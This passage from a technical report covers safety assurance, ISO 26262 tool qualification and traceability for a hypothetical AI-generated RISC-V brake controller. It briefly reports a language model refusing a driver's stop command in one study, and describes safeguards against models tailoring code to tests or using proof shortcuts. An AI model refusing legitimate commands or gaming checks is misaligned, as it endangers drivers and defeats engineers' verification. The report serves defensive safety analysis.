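# Safety assurance and fault diagnosis of machine-generated braking software

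## The braking program and the terms needed to discuss it

Most modern cars contain a small computer that adjusts brake pressure many times a second. An error in its program can cause a crash, so the manufacturer has to show before sale that the program is acceptably safe. Engineers call this safety assurance. If a car later fails to stop, investigators have to find the cause, which is fault diagnosis. Both jobs have long relied on source code, the human-readable text that programmers write and their colleagues review. They get harder when a machine writes the program, and harder still if the machine delivers only a binary, which is the finished program as the bytes that the processor executes. Some technologists predict that AI systems will deliver programs this way.

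The example in this report is a hypothetical program of 30,000 instructions that controls a car's brakes. A machine generated it for a RISC-V processor, a type explained below, and no source code exists. Nobody appears to have published such a program, but the example makes the difficulties concrete. Can anyone audit it, meaning inspect it well enough to vouch for it? What replaces traceability, the recorded links that normally lead from each hazard and requirement to the code and tests that address it, and back? If a car with this program failed to stop, how would engineers explain the failure?

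### One control cycle

In a conventional hydraulic system, the driver's foot supplies the basic braking. The pedal moves a piston, which raises the pressure of the brake fluid and so presses the pads against the discs. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) analyses a generic system of this kind for the US road-safety regulator. An electronic control unit (ECU), the embedded computer that runs a vehicle function, also acts on the hydraulic path through a modulator, a block of valves with a pump. The valves can hold or release the pressure at a wheel, and the pump can raise pressure even when the driver's foot is off the pedal.

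Control programs like this usually run as a loop with a fixed period. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes this arrangement in Scania trucks, where a scheduler calls each software module every 10 milliseconds. The module typically reads its inputs, computes its results, writes them back and waits for the next call. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels about 28 centimetres in 10 milliseconds.

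Antilock braking (ABS) keeps the wheels from locking. On each pass, the program first reads each wheel's speed and whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal, the minimum inputs that Becker and colleagues list. Some designs also use the car's measured acceleration.

Next the program estimates the car's speed. In the system that Becker and colleagues analysed, the ECU calculates this reference speed, v_ref, from the wheel speeds. The estimate is least reliable when all four wheels slip at once, which is also when it matters most, because all four readings are then too low. A common remedy is to follow the fastest wheel and cap how quickly the estimate can fall, since tyre grip limits how quickly a car can slow down.

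From the reference speed the program computes the slip of each wheel:

slip = (v_ref − v_wheel) / v_ref

A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked wheel a slip of 1. If the car travels at 20 m/s while the wheel turns at a speed equivalent to 17 m/s, the slip is 3/20, or 15 percent. An error in v_ref causes an error in the calculated slip. If the program wrongly estimated the car's speed at 17 m/s, it would calculate zero slip for the same wheel, and ABS would not intervene.

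As slip grows from zero, the braking force between tyre and road rises to a peak and then declines. On hard surfaces, the peak is often at around 10 to 20 percent slip. The wheel is stable below the peak. Beyond it, more slip reduces the road force that keeps the wheel turning, so the same brake pressure slows the wheel further until it locks. A car with locked wheels generally takes longer to stop and responds poorly to steering.

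In the last step, the program commands the valves. At low slip, it doesn't change the pressure the driver applies. As a wheel nears the peak, the program closes the inlet valve to hold the pressure. If the wheel still slows too fast, the program releases pressure through an outlet valve, then lets it build again once the wheel has picked up speed. According to the supplier Bosch, ABS can reduce and restore the pressure up to 40 times a second. At that rate, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so a loop with Scania's 10-millisecond period would run only two or three times per cycle.

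On snow or sand, a locked wheel can stop the car sooner than a rolling one, and Becker and colleagues note that some ABS designs detect such surfaces and do not intervene. Whether a valve command is correct can therefore depend on the road surface as well as on the numbers in the program.

ABS reduces the brake pressure the driver has applied, so a fault in it can weaken braking even when every hose and piston is sound. In an example from Becker and colleagues, the program has commanded a pressure release at one wheel when new wheel-speed data stops arriving, perhaps because other messages have priority on the car's internal network. The program stays in its previous state, and the pressure keeps falling after the wheel has stopped slipping. Across the whole brake system, they listed 722 possible causes of unsafe commands. The largest group was external disturbances, with 200. They classed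 51 causes as software errors and 77 as an incomplete or incorrect model or calibration.

### Instructions, registers and the binary

A processor executes instructions, each of which performs one small operation, such as adding two numbers, copying a value from memory or jumping to another place in the program if a condition holds. An instruction set is the published list of these operations with the bit pattern for each. RISC-V is an open instruction set, meaning that anyone may design a processor for it without paying for the instruction set itself. *RISC-V Automotive Hub*, a promotional page from RISC-V International, the non-profit body that maintains the standard, lists control loops in braking systems among the uses of RISC-V.

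Most instructions work on registers, which are storage slots inside the processor. A standard RISC-V processor has 32 of them for whole numbers, and a running program constantly moves values between these slots and the much larger memory.

Programmers seldom write instructions by hand. In this industry they mostly write C, and a compiler translates it. Here is the slip formula in C, with speeds in whole centimetres per second and the result in thousandths, as a small controller without fractional arithmetic might compute it:

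```
slip = (v_ref - v_wheel) * 1000 / v_ref;
```

If v_ref is in register a0 and v_wheel in a1, a compiler could produce four RISC-V instructions:

```
sub  a5, a0, a1      subtract a1 from a0, put the result in a5
li   a4, 1000        put the number 1000 in a4
mul  a5, a5, a4      multiply a5 by a4
div  a0, a5, a0      divide a5 by a0, put the result in a0
```

An assembler encodes each line as bits. The subtraction becomes the four bytes B3 07 B5 40 in hexadecimal. A linker then joins the pieces of the program, assigns memory addresses and writes the binary.

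The names v_ref and v_wheel are gone, along with any comments and any sign that 1000 is a scaling factor. A compiler can separately save debug information, which maps instruction addresses to source lines, variables and types. The processor does not need this information, so manufacturers can leave it out of the car. If the program never had source code, there are no source lines to map to.

The four instructions also contain a mistake: they divide by v_ref, which is zero when the car stands still. RISC-V defines the result of an integer division by zero as −1 and raises no error, so the program would continue with a slip of −0.001, an ordinary value for a wheel that is rolling freely. Real code needs a check for low speed before the division. The mistake is easier to spot in C, where a reviewer can see that the divisor is a speed, than in the binary, where the reviewer first has to work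 out what a0 holds at that point.

### The size of the program

RISC-V instructions normally take four bytes each, so 30,000 of them occupy 120 kB. Many processors also accept a compressed two-byte form of the most common instructions. If half the instructions used it, the total would fall to 90 kB. Tables of constants, such as calibration values for a particular car model, take up additional space.

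The example program is small by automotive standards. Suppliers seldom publish the size of a brake ECU's software, so this comparison uses an average across a whole car. A premium car of about 2007 carried roughly 100 MB of binary code on some 70 embedded computers, or around 1.4 MB per computer, which is about twelve times the size of the example. That average is old and covers every kind of unit, so it gives only an order of magnitude. The hypothetical program is best thought of as the core of a brake controller, without the communication and diagnostic software that a production car would also need.

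Single functions can be much smaller. *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (2024) includes a 400-line C module that switches on the brake lights and a 150-line version of a power-steering backup module. If one line of C becomes roughly five to ten instructions, though this varies with the compiler, the braking program would correspond to 3,000 to 6,000 lines. The brake-light module has 17 low-level specifications, which state what particular parts of the code must do. At the same density, the braking program would need about 130 to 250.

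Running time is unlikely to be a problem. A processor that completes 100 million instructions a second would get through 30,000 in 0.3 milliseconds. Loops can repeat instructions, but the Scania modules contain no unbounded loops and no recursion (functions that call themselves), so the work in each cycle is finite. The program would be difficult for a person to read, because it would fill 600 pages at 50 instructions to a page and contain no names or comments.

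### How a hazard gets its ASIL

The amount of evidence that a manufacturer must produce depends on how dangerous a malfunction would be. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road-vehicle electronics, expresses this danger as an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. To assign a level, analysts consider a whole-vehicle hazard, such as loss of braking, in a particular driving situation. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The standard also governs how companies develop the software.

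Severity is the harm to people, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal ones). Exposure is how likely the car is to be in that driving situation, not how likely the malfunction is, and ranges from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability is the ability of the driver or others to avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). A table in the standard, which Becker and colleagues reproduce, turns the ratings into a level. When all three classes are 1 or above, adding the class numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 (the top class in all three ratings) gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals give QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality processes suffice.

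Loss of braking is rated D. In one of Becker and colleagues' examples, the driver brakes hard at between 40 and 100 km/h in heavy traffic on a good road, and the car does not respond. A collision at that speed can kill (S3), the situation takes up more than a tenth of driving time (E4), and the driver can do little about it (C3). A fault that makes the car swerve during an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at over 100 km/h has the same severity and controllability, but drivers rarely make such manoeuvres (E2), so it is rated B. Becker and colleagues assessed 201 driving situations, and under the standard each hazard takes the strictest rating it receives in any of them. Unintended deceleration was also rated D, as was the loss of steering control when wheels lock. A designer therefore cannot ensure safety by having the program brake harder whenever the right response is uncertain.

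The ratings involve judgement. For unintended acceleration caused by the brake system, the analysts could not agree whether one scenario was C2 or C3. They also studied a generic design, and each manufacturer has to rate its own. Still, the result for braking does not seem to depend on hydraulics. Schrade analysed electromechanical brakes, in which electric actuators replace the hydraulic ones, and concluded that a system that uses only these brakes must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D.

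Suppliers also obtain ASIL certificates for components. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, report that a RISC-V processor core from Andes Technology gained full ASIL D certification in 2025. Its protections include dual-core lockstep, in which two cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares the results. Lockstep can catch a hardware fault in one core but not an error in the program, because both cores would execute the same wrong instruction and produce the same result.

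### The safety case

A manufacturer uses its evidence to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into narrower claims until a test report, an analysis or a proof can support each one directly. For the braking program, the top claim might be that the controller will not cause a loss of braking. A narrower claim might be that the controller never releases pressure at a wheel for longer than a fixed time without fresh data on that wheel's speed.

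A safety case can also show that evidence is missing. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) present a safety case for a car that a language model helps to steer. They narrowed the top claim to the danger of delayed steering and divided that danger by cause. The model might respond too slowly, or its behaviour might depart from what people intend. They found the available solutions incomplete for both causes, so the argument did not establish the top claim.

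### Programs by language models, and language models that drive

In the system that Feakins and colleagues tested, the language model helps control the car while it is moving. Speech recognition transcribes the driver's command, the model interprets it, and software turns the output into a script that actuates the vehicle. The researchers ran four models on 30 spoken commands, and one model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers came back in under 0.1 seconds, but even 0.1 seconds is ten cycles of a 10-millisecond loop, and some of the models that perform better on other tasks took many seconds.

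The hypothetical braking program is a different case, because a language model may write the software but has no part in running it. *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* describes an experiment in which a model writes ordinary C, a standard compiler translates it, and a verification tool checks the C against formal specifications, which are mathematical statements of the required behaviour. The compiled program in the car is a fixed sequence of bytes that computes the same valve commands whenever the inputs and stored values are the same.

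## How a machine writes control code and how far the generator can be trusted

Machines have written vehicle control software for decades. An engineer draws the controller as a diagram, and a generator turns the diagram into C. Language models can now write the C themselves, and some researchers have them write the lower-level code that normally only a compiler produces. As a model's output gets closer to the binary, people have less text to read, and trust in the tool becomes harder to justify.

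### Four routes to a binary

Simulink, a modelling program from MathWorks, represents a controller as blocks joined by lines. The slip calculation would be a subtraction block feeding a multiplication block, which feeds a division block. MathWorks also sells Embedded Coder, which orders the blocks so that each has its inputs before it runs, then writes C for each block by fixed rules. SCADE KCG does the same job for SCADE, a modelling language with a precise mathematical definition that aircraft makers use for flight controls. Given the same model, version and settings, either tool writes the same C every time. Engineers can read both the diagram and the C, and comments in the C can name the block that each line came from.

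Developers of business software have worked in a similar way. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, describes GeneXus, a system whose users maintained a model of their data and rules and did not read the Cobol, Java or C# it generated. He attributes the strong guarantees of such generators to their narrow, fixed models. An English requirement such as "release the pressure when the wheel is about to lock" could have many meanings, unlike a subtraction block, which has one.

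A language model can write C directly from the English requirement, without a diagram, and a standard compiler then translates the C. Engineers can still review the C and run existing analysis tools on it. But no fixed rule connects the requirement to the code, and any comment the model adds to link a line to a requirement may be wrong.

A language model can also skip C. Compilers translate in stages and hold the half-translated program in an intermediate representation. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, has one with a text form, in which the slip calculation takes three lines:

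```
%diff   = sub i32 %v_ref, %v_wheel
%scaled = mul i32 %diff, 1000
%slip   = sdiv i32 %scaled, %v_ref
```

In LLVM code, i32 means a 32-bit whole number. Meaningful names help a reader, but LLVM does not require them. Assembly is a step lower and has registers instead of variables, so a reader depends on labels and any comments the model adds.

If the model outputs the binary directly, the only readable texts are the tests and the prompt or specification it started from, and no assembler checks for malformed lines. The subtraction that begins the slip calculation is encoded as the bytes B3 07 B5 40. Changing one bit, so that the last byte is 00 instead of 40, would make the instruction add the two speeds. For a freely rolling wheel, the program would then compute a slip of 200 percent instead of zero and, unless it rejected the impossible value, release that wheel's brake.

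### The prediction that source code would disappear

In February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, predicted that programmers would soon skip source code altogether. Perhaps by the end of the year, in words that NDTV quotes, "you don't even bother doing coding. The AI just creates the binary directly." He added that AI could create a much more efficient binary than any compiler. NDTV gives the setting only as a conference. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (2026) places the remark at an all-hands meeting of xAI, and Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart (2)* (2026) dates such a meeting to 11 February. The claim had reached the Balkan press within days, in Mondo's *Programiranje kakvo poznajemo nestaje do kraja 2026?*

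The main objection in *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* is that compilers and language models do different things. A compiler applies rules that preserve the meaning of a program, and engineers can check the result against the definition of the programming language. A language model produces a plausible continuation of a text, with no guarantee that the meaning is preserved. The essay adds that without source code, developers can no longer compare two versions line by line, review each other's changes, trace a crash to a line, or compile the same program for a different processor.

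It also quotes Glauber Costa, founder of the software company Turso, who objected to the cost. He argued that compilation is a solved problem that takes only cheap processor time, while a language model uses tokens, the units of text for which providers charge. The cost matters little for a brake controller. At $25 per million output tokens, the essay's price for Claude Opus 4.6, a 120 kB binary would cost about $3 at one token per byte. A thousand attempts would cost $3,000, a small sum for a program that a manufacturer might install in a million cars.

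Accuracy is a more serious problem. If a model got each instruction right 99.9 percent of the time, a program of 30,000 instructions would contain about 30 wrong ones. To have an even chance of writing a flawless program, the model would need an error rate of at most about one in 43,000 instructions, assuming errors occur independently. These figures are only rough, because real errors probably cluster and a model that can run its program may find and repair many of them.

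Costa also argued that an AI better at compiling than today's compilers would write a new compiler and use that. A language model has already written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines, though not a better one, which Jones (2026) examined in *An LLM generated C compiler*. The compiler translated correct C into working code in his small tests. At least one of its optimisations had no effect, although code for it existed, and it did very poorly at detecting C that breaks the language's semantic rules. That weakness would matter in a brake project, where developers rely on the compiler to warn them of such mistakes.

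Musk's deadline is the end of December 2026, and as of early October nobody appears to have released a production program that a language model wrote directly as a binary. On 31 August, he wrote more broadly that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Raj, 2026, *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*). That would include writing binaries, though he did not mention them.

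### What language models have managed in experiments

*Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as compilers. Its benchmark, CompilerEval, contains 20 short C routines, including matrix multiplication, image rotation and two signal filters. A model had to translate each routine into assembly. The researchers inserted each translation into a prepared program, ran it, and used standard compilers to check whether it was correct.

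Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models Zhang and colleagues first compared, succeeded in 27.85 percent of attempts on x86, the instruction set of most PCs. It succeeded in 35.02 percent on ARM and 32.30 percent on a RISC-V board. The researchers suggest that ARM and RISC-V are easier because their instructions are simpler. OpenAI's o1, which reasons through a problem before it answers, scored 5 percentage points higher than GPT-4o.

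The types of error matter more for braking than the averages. The researchers counted about 18,400 errors across the four models. About 88 percent were compilation errors, such as invalid instructions and misused registers, so the faulty program never ran. Only 622 errors, about 3 percent, came from programs that ran and produced a wrong result. These would be the most dangerous in a brake controller because no tool reports them. A model that emitted bytes directly would bypass the assembler, so some of the mistakes the assembler now catches would end up in the running program.

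*QiMeng-NeuComBack* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gave models an easier starting point. Its benchmark, NeuComBack, begins with LLVM intermediate code, so a model has to perform only the compiler's final translation into assembly. Each model could correct itself up to twice. On 151 programs with intricate loops, GPT-4o got 3 right, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 69, or 45.70 percent.

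The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 analyse its own debugging attempts and turn the lessons into rules for its prompt, for example on how to pass parameters through memory. On 25 programs unseen during this process, its score rose from 11 to 16 on x86 and, according to the detailed results, from 9 to 18 on ARM. The abstract instead gives the ARM score as 58 percent, which is not a whole number of programs out of 25.

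Of the 25 x86 programs, 16 were correct, and 14 of those ran faster after further optimisation than the output of clang, a standard compiler, at a high optimisation setting. This gives some support to Musk's claim about efficiency. But the other 9 programs were wrong, and a brake controller that needs less than 1 millisecond in every 10 would benefit little from extra speed.

The tasks in both benchmarks are quite different from writing a brake controller. The signal filters in CompilerEval resemble the smoothing of wheel-speed readings, and many of the 200 simpler programs in NeuComBack come from embedded systems. But each task is a short piece of code that someone has already written in another form, so the model doesn't have to decide what the program should do.

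These scores also come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Di Santi had GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, write LLVM intermediate code from two specifications, with no existing program to translate. One specification covered order pricing, with discounts, tax and rounding. The other covered authorization, which means deciding whether to allow a request under fixed rules. The model wrote ten programs for each specification, each without seeing any it had already written. Each pricing program was tested on 1,013 cases and each authorization program on 1,020, of which 1,000 were random in both domains. All 20 programs passed every case.

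Di Santi presents this as evidence that independently generated programs can behave alike on the tested cases, but says it does not prove any of them correct. He also notes that ten programs per domain give only a loose bound on the failure rate. At 95 percent confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent. The model generated only intermediate code, which a compiler then translated into machine code.

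The subject matter also made checking easy, because each order stands alone and a second program can recompute its price. A brake controller, by contrast, stores the reference speed and valve states from one cycle to the next, has to finish on time, and may need to respond differently on snow. Di Santi lists stored data and interacting modules among the open problems.

Research on automotive software has mostly focused on source code. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a language model write adaptive cruise control software, which controls a car's throttle and brakes to keep it at a distance from the car ahead. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on their own hardware because automotive data is sensitive. Each draft of the C++ code had to contain the expected function, compile, pass an automated check of coding rules, and pass unit tests of individual functions.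 If a draft failed, the model tried again. The researchers recommend hiding the details of failed unit tests from the model so that it cannot tailor its code to them.

Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 iterations, 8 of them for the unit tests. The finished programs then controlled a simulated car following another car whose behaviour varied at random. All three programs kept a gap of roughly 10 metres and stayed within the braking limit of 5 m/s².

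This experiment is the closest of these to braking, but cruise control only requests a deceleration, which the brake controller has to deliver, and the code ran on a powerful PC with simulated sensors. The outcome also depended on a target that people chose. A program that kept a 10-metre gap at 100 km/h on a motorway would meet that target but still be dangerous, because the car would cover the gap in 0.36 seconds. By contrast, the minimum gap in the researchers' own formula increases with speed.

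Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues warn in *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) that language models can invent signals that a car does not have. They use a model to examine code as well as to write it. The model reduces emergency-brake code to a chain of events, and conventional software compares the chain with safety rules. Their examples of faulty code include a car that accelerates when it detects a pedestrian, one that waits for a laser sensor it doesn't have, and one that stops before it has detected anyone. They also cite work by Nouri and colleagues, who tried several models on four automotive functions, including cruise control and evasive steering.

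### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

ISO 26262 requires a manufacturer to judge how far it relies on each software tool. The judgement covers a particular version, configuration and use of the tool.

Engineers first rate the tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into safety-related software nor fail to detect one. In every other case it is TI2. They then rate how likely the development process is to prevent or detect the tool's mistakes. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 anything less. The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

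| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The numbering can mislead, because a higher level means that the manufacturer needs more evidence about the tool. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, which is the formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its use. At TCL2 and TCL3 the standard offers four methods:

- evidence from past use of the tool
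- an assessment of how its maker developed it
- validation, meaning tests of the tool against its own requirements
- development of the tool to a safety standard

For ASIL D software, the standard highly recommends validation and development to a safety standard at both levels. It recommends the other two methods less strongly.

A compiler is TI2 because any error in its translation can end up in the car's software. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers after testing them with random programs. The detection rating depends on what the manufacturer does after compilation. If engineers test the C only on a PC, with a different compiler, they never test the binary that runs in the car, which points to TD3 and therefore TCL3. If they repeat the tests on the car's processor and compare the results with a simulation of the model,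 they can argue for TD2. They might justify TD1 if the tests covered the binary thoroughly enough. When a compiler needs qualification, manufacturers commonly run a large suite of test programs organised around the rules of C, using the same compiler version and settings as the project.

The makers of rule-based generators do much of this work in advance. KCG's developers followed the strictest aviation rules for such tools. MathWorks supplies qualification material for Embedded Coder and recommends a workflow in which engineers check the generated code against the model.

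### Why a language model is hard to qualify

A language model that writes brake code is also rated TI2. If later steps would not reliably catch its mistakes, it is rated TD3, which makes it TCL3, and the manufacturer would have to qualify the model itself.

Validation requires a statement of what the tool should produce for each input. For a compiler, the definition of C provides this by giving a meaning to every valid program. The compiler handles all these programs with a limited set of rules, so a test of one subtraction is also evidence about others. No document defines the correct C for a paragraph of English, and a model that handles one wording well may fail on a paraphrase. Under ISO 26262, validation should also cover abnormal conditions. A test suite of only correct programs would have missed the main weakness of the compiler that Jones examined.

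A language model normally chooses each token at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can produce different programs, and a successful test shows only that one of them was right. Engineers can turn off the random choice, but small differences in arithmetic on shared servers can still change the output. Even if a model always produced the same program from a given prompt, changing the prompt could change the program.

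Evidence from past use applies only to the version that was used, and providers of online models replace versions frequently. A manufacturer can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of a model on its own machines, since Kirchner and Knoll showed that a model small enough to run locally can write usable code. A fixed copy makes evidence from past use meaningful, but it does not limit the range of prompts. The remaining methods offer little help because they assume that a tool's maker worked from requirements to a design and then to code, whereas a language model gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of text.

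Manufacturers can reduce the problem by giving the model less to do. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, distinguishes models that write or translate code from models that only select among a compiler's existing options. A poor selection may make the program slower, but the compiler still does the translation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that when a model changes code directly, the workflow needs a step that validates the output.

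ISO 26262 permits this approach. If there is high confidence that independent checks would catch a wrong program, the model is rated TD1 and therefore TCL1, which requires no tool qualification. The manufacturer then has to show that each program meets its requirements, regardless of how the model produced it.

A verifier that misses an error can let a dangerous program through, so it is TI2 and the manufacturer has to rate it too. A verifier is easier to rate than a language model because it has a fixed definition of what it should accept. The checks also have to be independent of the model. Di Santi warns that a model judging its own output, or a similar model's, is likely to approve the same flawed logic.

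### Djinnlang, a compiler with a language model inside

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a programming language built around such checks. The programmer writes only constraints on the output. A conventional translator turns these into proof obligations (statements that need a proof) in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The language model writes the executable code and the proofs. If the verifier rejects them, the model reads the error messages and tries again.

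The system also stops the model from changing the task. Before verification, it translates the specification again and checks that every obligation appears word for word in the model's file. It rejects any file that contains certain shortcuts, such as the keyword "assume", which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof.

Ordinary verification shows that a program satisfies its specification, but a loose specification can admit bad programs. If it required only that slip lie between 0 and 1,000 thousandths, a program that always returned 0 would pass, and ABS would never act. Djinnlang therefore demands proof that the specification allows only one output for each input. Let pre(x) mean that x is a valid input, and q(x, o) that o is an acceptable output for it. The condition is then:

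for all x, o₁, o₂: if pre(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂

The model must also prove that every valid input has at least one acceptable output, which rules out contradictory specifications. The slip calculation might look like this in Djinnlang's notation:

```
func slip(v_ref: int, v_wheel: int) -> s: int
requires v_ref >= 0 && v_wheel >= 0:
  if v_ref > 0:
    s = (v_ref - v_wheel) * 1000 / v_ref
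```

This version does not define the slip when v_ref is zero. Two programs could return different values for a stationary car and both satisfy the specification, so uniqueness cannot be proved and Djinnlang rejects the specification. The programmer has to decide what the value should be. A compiler would accept the C version, which had the same gap.

Henniger and colleagues tested a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met all 256 obligations. Fable's programs took 21 hours and cost about $1,026, most of it spent on making them faster. Astra's took 33 minutes and cost about $47.

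The researchers also wrote a 4,088-line specification of Djinnlang's own translator, which produced 2,106 obligations. Astra met them all, using an estimated $1,950 of tokens. While drafting the specification, the researchers found four mistakes in it because the corresponding proofs were impossible. The specification is about as long as the braking program's C source would be, so length alone may not rule out the method for a brake controller.

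Timing and memory are greater obstacles, because Djinnlang's specifications do not cover them. On hard Sudoku puzzles, Fable's optimised solver took 0.13 seconds and Astra's took 47.84. Astra's first compressor passed verification but crashed in the speed tests because it ran out of stack, the memory a program uses for function calls. A brake controller that missed its 10-millisecond deadline or crashed could be as dangerous as one that miscalculated slip. Henniger and colleagues propose letting programmers specify running-time limits in future versions.

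Djinnlang also relies on Dafny to produce C#, and C# programs normally need more supporting software than a small brake ECU carries. A manufacturer would need a different way to produce RISC-V code, and would have to rate that compiler too unless engineers could prove properties of the binary itself.

The requirement for a single output also suits calculating slip better than controlling valves. Several pressure commands may be equally safe at a given moment, and the programmer would have to choose one and specify it exactly. Henniger and colleagues accept that, under this rule, a specification language is hardly different from a programming language. Engineers would have to review a brake controller's specification as carefully as they now review C code.

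## How traceability ties an instruction to a safety requirement

Even a carefully reviewed specification leaves open which instructions in the car carry it out. Manufacturers normally answer that with traceability records.

### One chain from a hazard to an instruction

The chain below guards against the failure that Becker and colleagues described, in which the program keeps releasing brake pressure at a wheel after that wheel's speed data stops arriving. The identifiers, addresses and time limits are made-up examples.

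| Level | Record |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-01: unintended loss of braking, ASIL D |
| Safety goal | SG-01: the controller shall not cause a loss of braking while the driver is braking |
| Functional safety requirement | FSR-04: ABS shall reduce pressure at a wheel only while valid data shows that the wheel is slipping |
| Technical safety requirement | TSR-12: within 50 ms of a wheel's last valid speed message, the ECU shall restore the driver's pressure at that wheel |
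| Software requirement | SWR-87: when a wheel's speed data is three cycles old, the program shall set its valve command to APPLY |
| Design unit | valve_select, the function that chooses each valve command |
| Source line | valve_select.c, line 212 |
| Instruction addresses | 80004A1C to 80004A2C |
| Test case | TC-341: stop the front-left speed messages during a pressure release and expect APPLY on the third cycle |
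| Test result | TC-341 passed on build 5.2, on the car's processor |

The functional requirement describes behaviour without specifying hardware. The technical requirement assigns that behaviour to the ECU and sets a deadline. The valves and brake fluid take up part of the 50 milliseconds, so the software gets three 10-millisecond cycles.

Line 212 might read:

```
if (age[w] >= 3) cmd[w] = APPLY;
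```

A compiler could turn it into five instructions:

```
80004A1C  lbu   a5, 0(a3)           load the age of this wheel's data
80004A20  li    a4, 2               put the number 2 in a4
80004A24  bgeu  a4, a5, 80004A30    if 2 is at least the age, jump past the next two
80004A28  li    a5, 1               put the number 1, meaning APPLY, in a5
80004A2C  sb    a5, 0(a2)           store it as this wheel's valve command
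```

The compiler replaced the 3 in the requirement with a test for whether the age is 2 or less, which is equivalent for whole numbers. An engineer who searched the binary for a 3 would therefore not find this limit.

An engineer can trace a loss of braking down the chain to the code and tests that protect against it. A requirement with no code below it points to a missing function. The engineer can also trace an instruction up the chain to find out why it exists, and code with no requirement above it is functionality that nobody asked for. An earlier version of NASA's *SWE-052* also requires links from software requirements to recorded defects, so that engineers can see which hazard a bug affects.

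Suppose someone proposes waiting five cycles instead of three because speed messages sometimes arrive late. Following the chain up to TSR-12 shows that five cycles would use the whole 50 milliseconds and leave no time for the valves. The same line should also link to the hazard of losing steering control when wheels lock, because restoring the pressure on a slippery road could lock the wheel.

### What ISO 26262 asks for

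Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers supporting processes, including the management of requirements. *Traceability of Functional Safety Requirements in Automotive IP SoCs*, by Chonnad, Litovtchenko and Bhardwaj, quotes the clause on what each safety requirement must reference. Every requirement needs a reference to its source at the level above, a second to the requirements derived from it or "to its realization in the design", and a third to the verification specification, which sets out how engineers will check it.

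NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* goes through the relevant clauses one by one for the company's ASIL D process. Each requirement should have a unique identifier, a status and an ASIL. It should be unambiguous, feasible and verifiable, and it should not dictate the implementation. A verification plan specifies the exact file versions, the pass and fail criteria, the test environment, the steps to take when something goes wrong, and what engineers must verify again after a change. In NVIDIA's process, nobody may review their own work.

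Part 6 covers software development, from safety requirements through design and coding to tests of the finished embedded software. It calls for coding guidelines that limit complexity, restrict the programming language to a safer subset and enforce strong typing, which stops programmers from accidentally using one kind of value as another. For ASIL D it highly recommends inspection, static analysis, tests derived from requirements and fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause errors. It also highly recommends MC/DC, a demanding measure of test coverage that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If engineers test a unit away from the car's processor, they have to analyse the differences in source and object code (the compiler's output) and add tests where needed.

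Some of these rules make little sense for machine code. For example, Part 6 discourages unconditional jumps, but compilers routinely produce them for loops and if-else statements. Registers also have no types, so the instruction set doesn't prevent a program from adding a speed to a pressure.

NVIDIA's engineers write in Ada, a language common in aviation, and mostly in SPARK, a subset of Ada whose programs a verification tool can prove correct. When the tool has proved that the code meets a requirement, NVIDIA's process drops the trace links from that requirement to the design and code, and also the tests. NVIDIA argues that the remaining risk is too small for the links to bring much benefit. This exception could matter for machine-generated programs, because if someone could prove that a whole binary meets SWR-87, it would be less important to know which five instructions implement the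 requirement.

The exception doesn't extend that far today. The proofs apply to SPARK source code, and the process assumes a handwritten implementation. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the process also excludes units that mix Ada with C, C++ or assembly. Unproved requirements still need trace links and tests.

### The records that hold the chain

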